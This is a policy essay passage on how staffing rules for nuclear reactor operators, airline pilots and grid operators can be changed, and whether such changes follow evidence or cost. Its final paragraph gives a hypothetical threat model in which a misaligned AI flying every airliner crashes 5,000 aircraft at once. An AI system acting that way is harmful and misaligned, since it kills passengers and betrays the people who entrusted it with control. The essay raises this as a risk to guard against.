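The American staffing rules differ in who can change them and in how much can change while the wording stays the same.

| Requirement | Who can change it | What can change without an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| An operator licence for individuals who manipulate reactor controls | Congress | The NRC decides what a licence involves |
| Minimum crew at existing reactors | The NRC, after public comment | The NRC can approve a smaller crew for a particular plant |
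| Two pilots on every airline flight | The FAA, after public comment | The FAA can grant an airline an exemption |
| 1,500 flight hours for airline pilots | Congress | The FAA can credit some academic courses |
| A certified operator at each grid operating desk | NERC, with FERC's approval | A company can merge or abolish desks |

A statute is the hardest of these to repeal, because both houses of Congress must normally pass a bill and the president must sign it. But the operator's job could shrink without any change to the law. The NRC can comply with the Atomic Energy Act by requiring an examined and medically checked operator in every control room, or by allowing a generally licensed one who may go years without touching the controls.

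Nobody can read the two-pilot rule as allowing one pilot, but the FAA can repeal it without Congress. The agency would have to publish a proposal, answer the main objections and defend its reasons in court if somebody sued. Airlines that fly abroad would also need other countries to accept smaller crews. Opponents of smaller crews argued in a paper for the 42nd Assembly of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that changing the two-pilot minimum would take extensive work by governments and airlines. Harris (2023) points out in *Single-pilot airline operations* that Britain's two-pilot requirement is in legislation.

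Rules last longest when a statute sets a specific number, as with the 1,500-hour requirement for airline pilots, but they are also hardest to correct if the number is wrong. The grid has neither protection, because PER-003-2 is not a statute and sets no minimum number of people.

### Evidence or cost

On one reading of this history, staffing rules change with the evidence, as they should. The government required flight engineers after accidents and let airlines drop them when the work had shrunk, and flying kept getting safer. EASA rejected a proposal from large manufacturers because they had not shown it was safe. If regulators had kept requiring flight engineers, passengers would have paid higher fares for no measurable benefit.

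The other interpretation is that staffing rules give way when companies want to cut costs. Manufacturers took the one-pilot proposal to EASA. Workers are pushing back, and EASA's *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (2025) describes the subject as "very sensitive" and attracting growing attention from unions. But a union can usually only delay a change, as the pilots did on the 737, while a company that is refused can try again with a new study when the technology improves. An approval is also hard to reverse once airlines own aircraft with fewer cockpit seats.

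So far, the aviation record fits the first reading better. Cost determined which changes regulators considered, but in 1981 and 2025 they examined real evidence and reached defensible answers. The reactor rules are harder to judge because no plant has yet run with the smallest proposed crews.

Staffing rules that yield to evidence may not protect against an AI takeover, because the evidence covers only accidents that have already happened or that analysts know how to model. Suppose an AI system flew every airliner and had one fatal accident in 10 million flights. With about 40 million flights a year, that would mean four fatal accidents a year instead of the present seven. Suppose also that each year there was a one-in-1,000 chance that the AI would prove misaligned and crash 5,000 aircraft at once. That would add an average of five crashes a year, for a total of nine, making the AI more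 dangerous than today's crews. Yet there would be a 98% chance of going 20 years without such a disaster, and during that time the accident figures would support removing the pilots.
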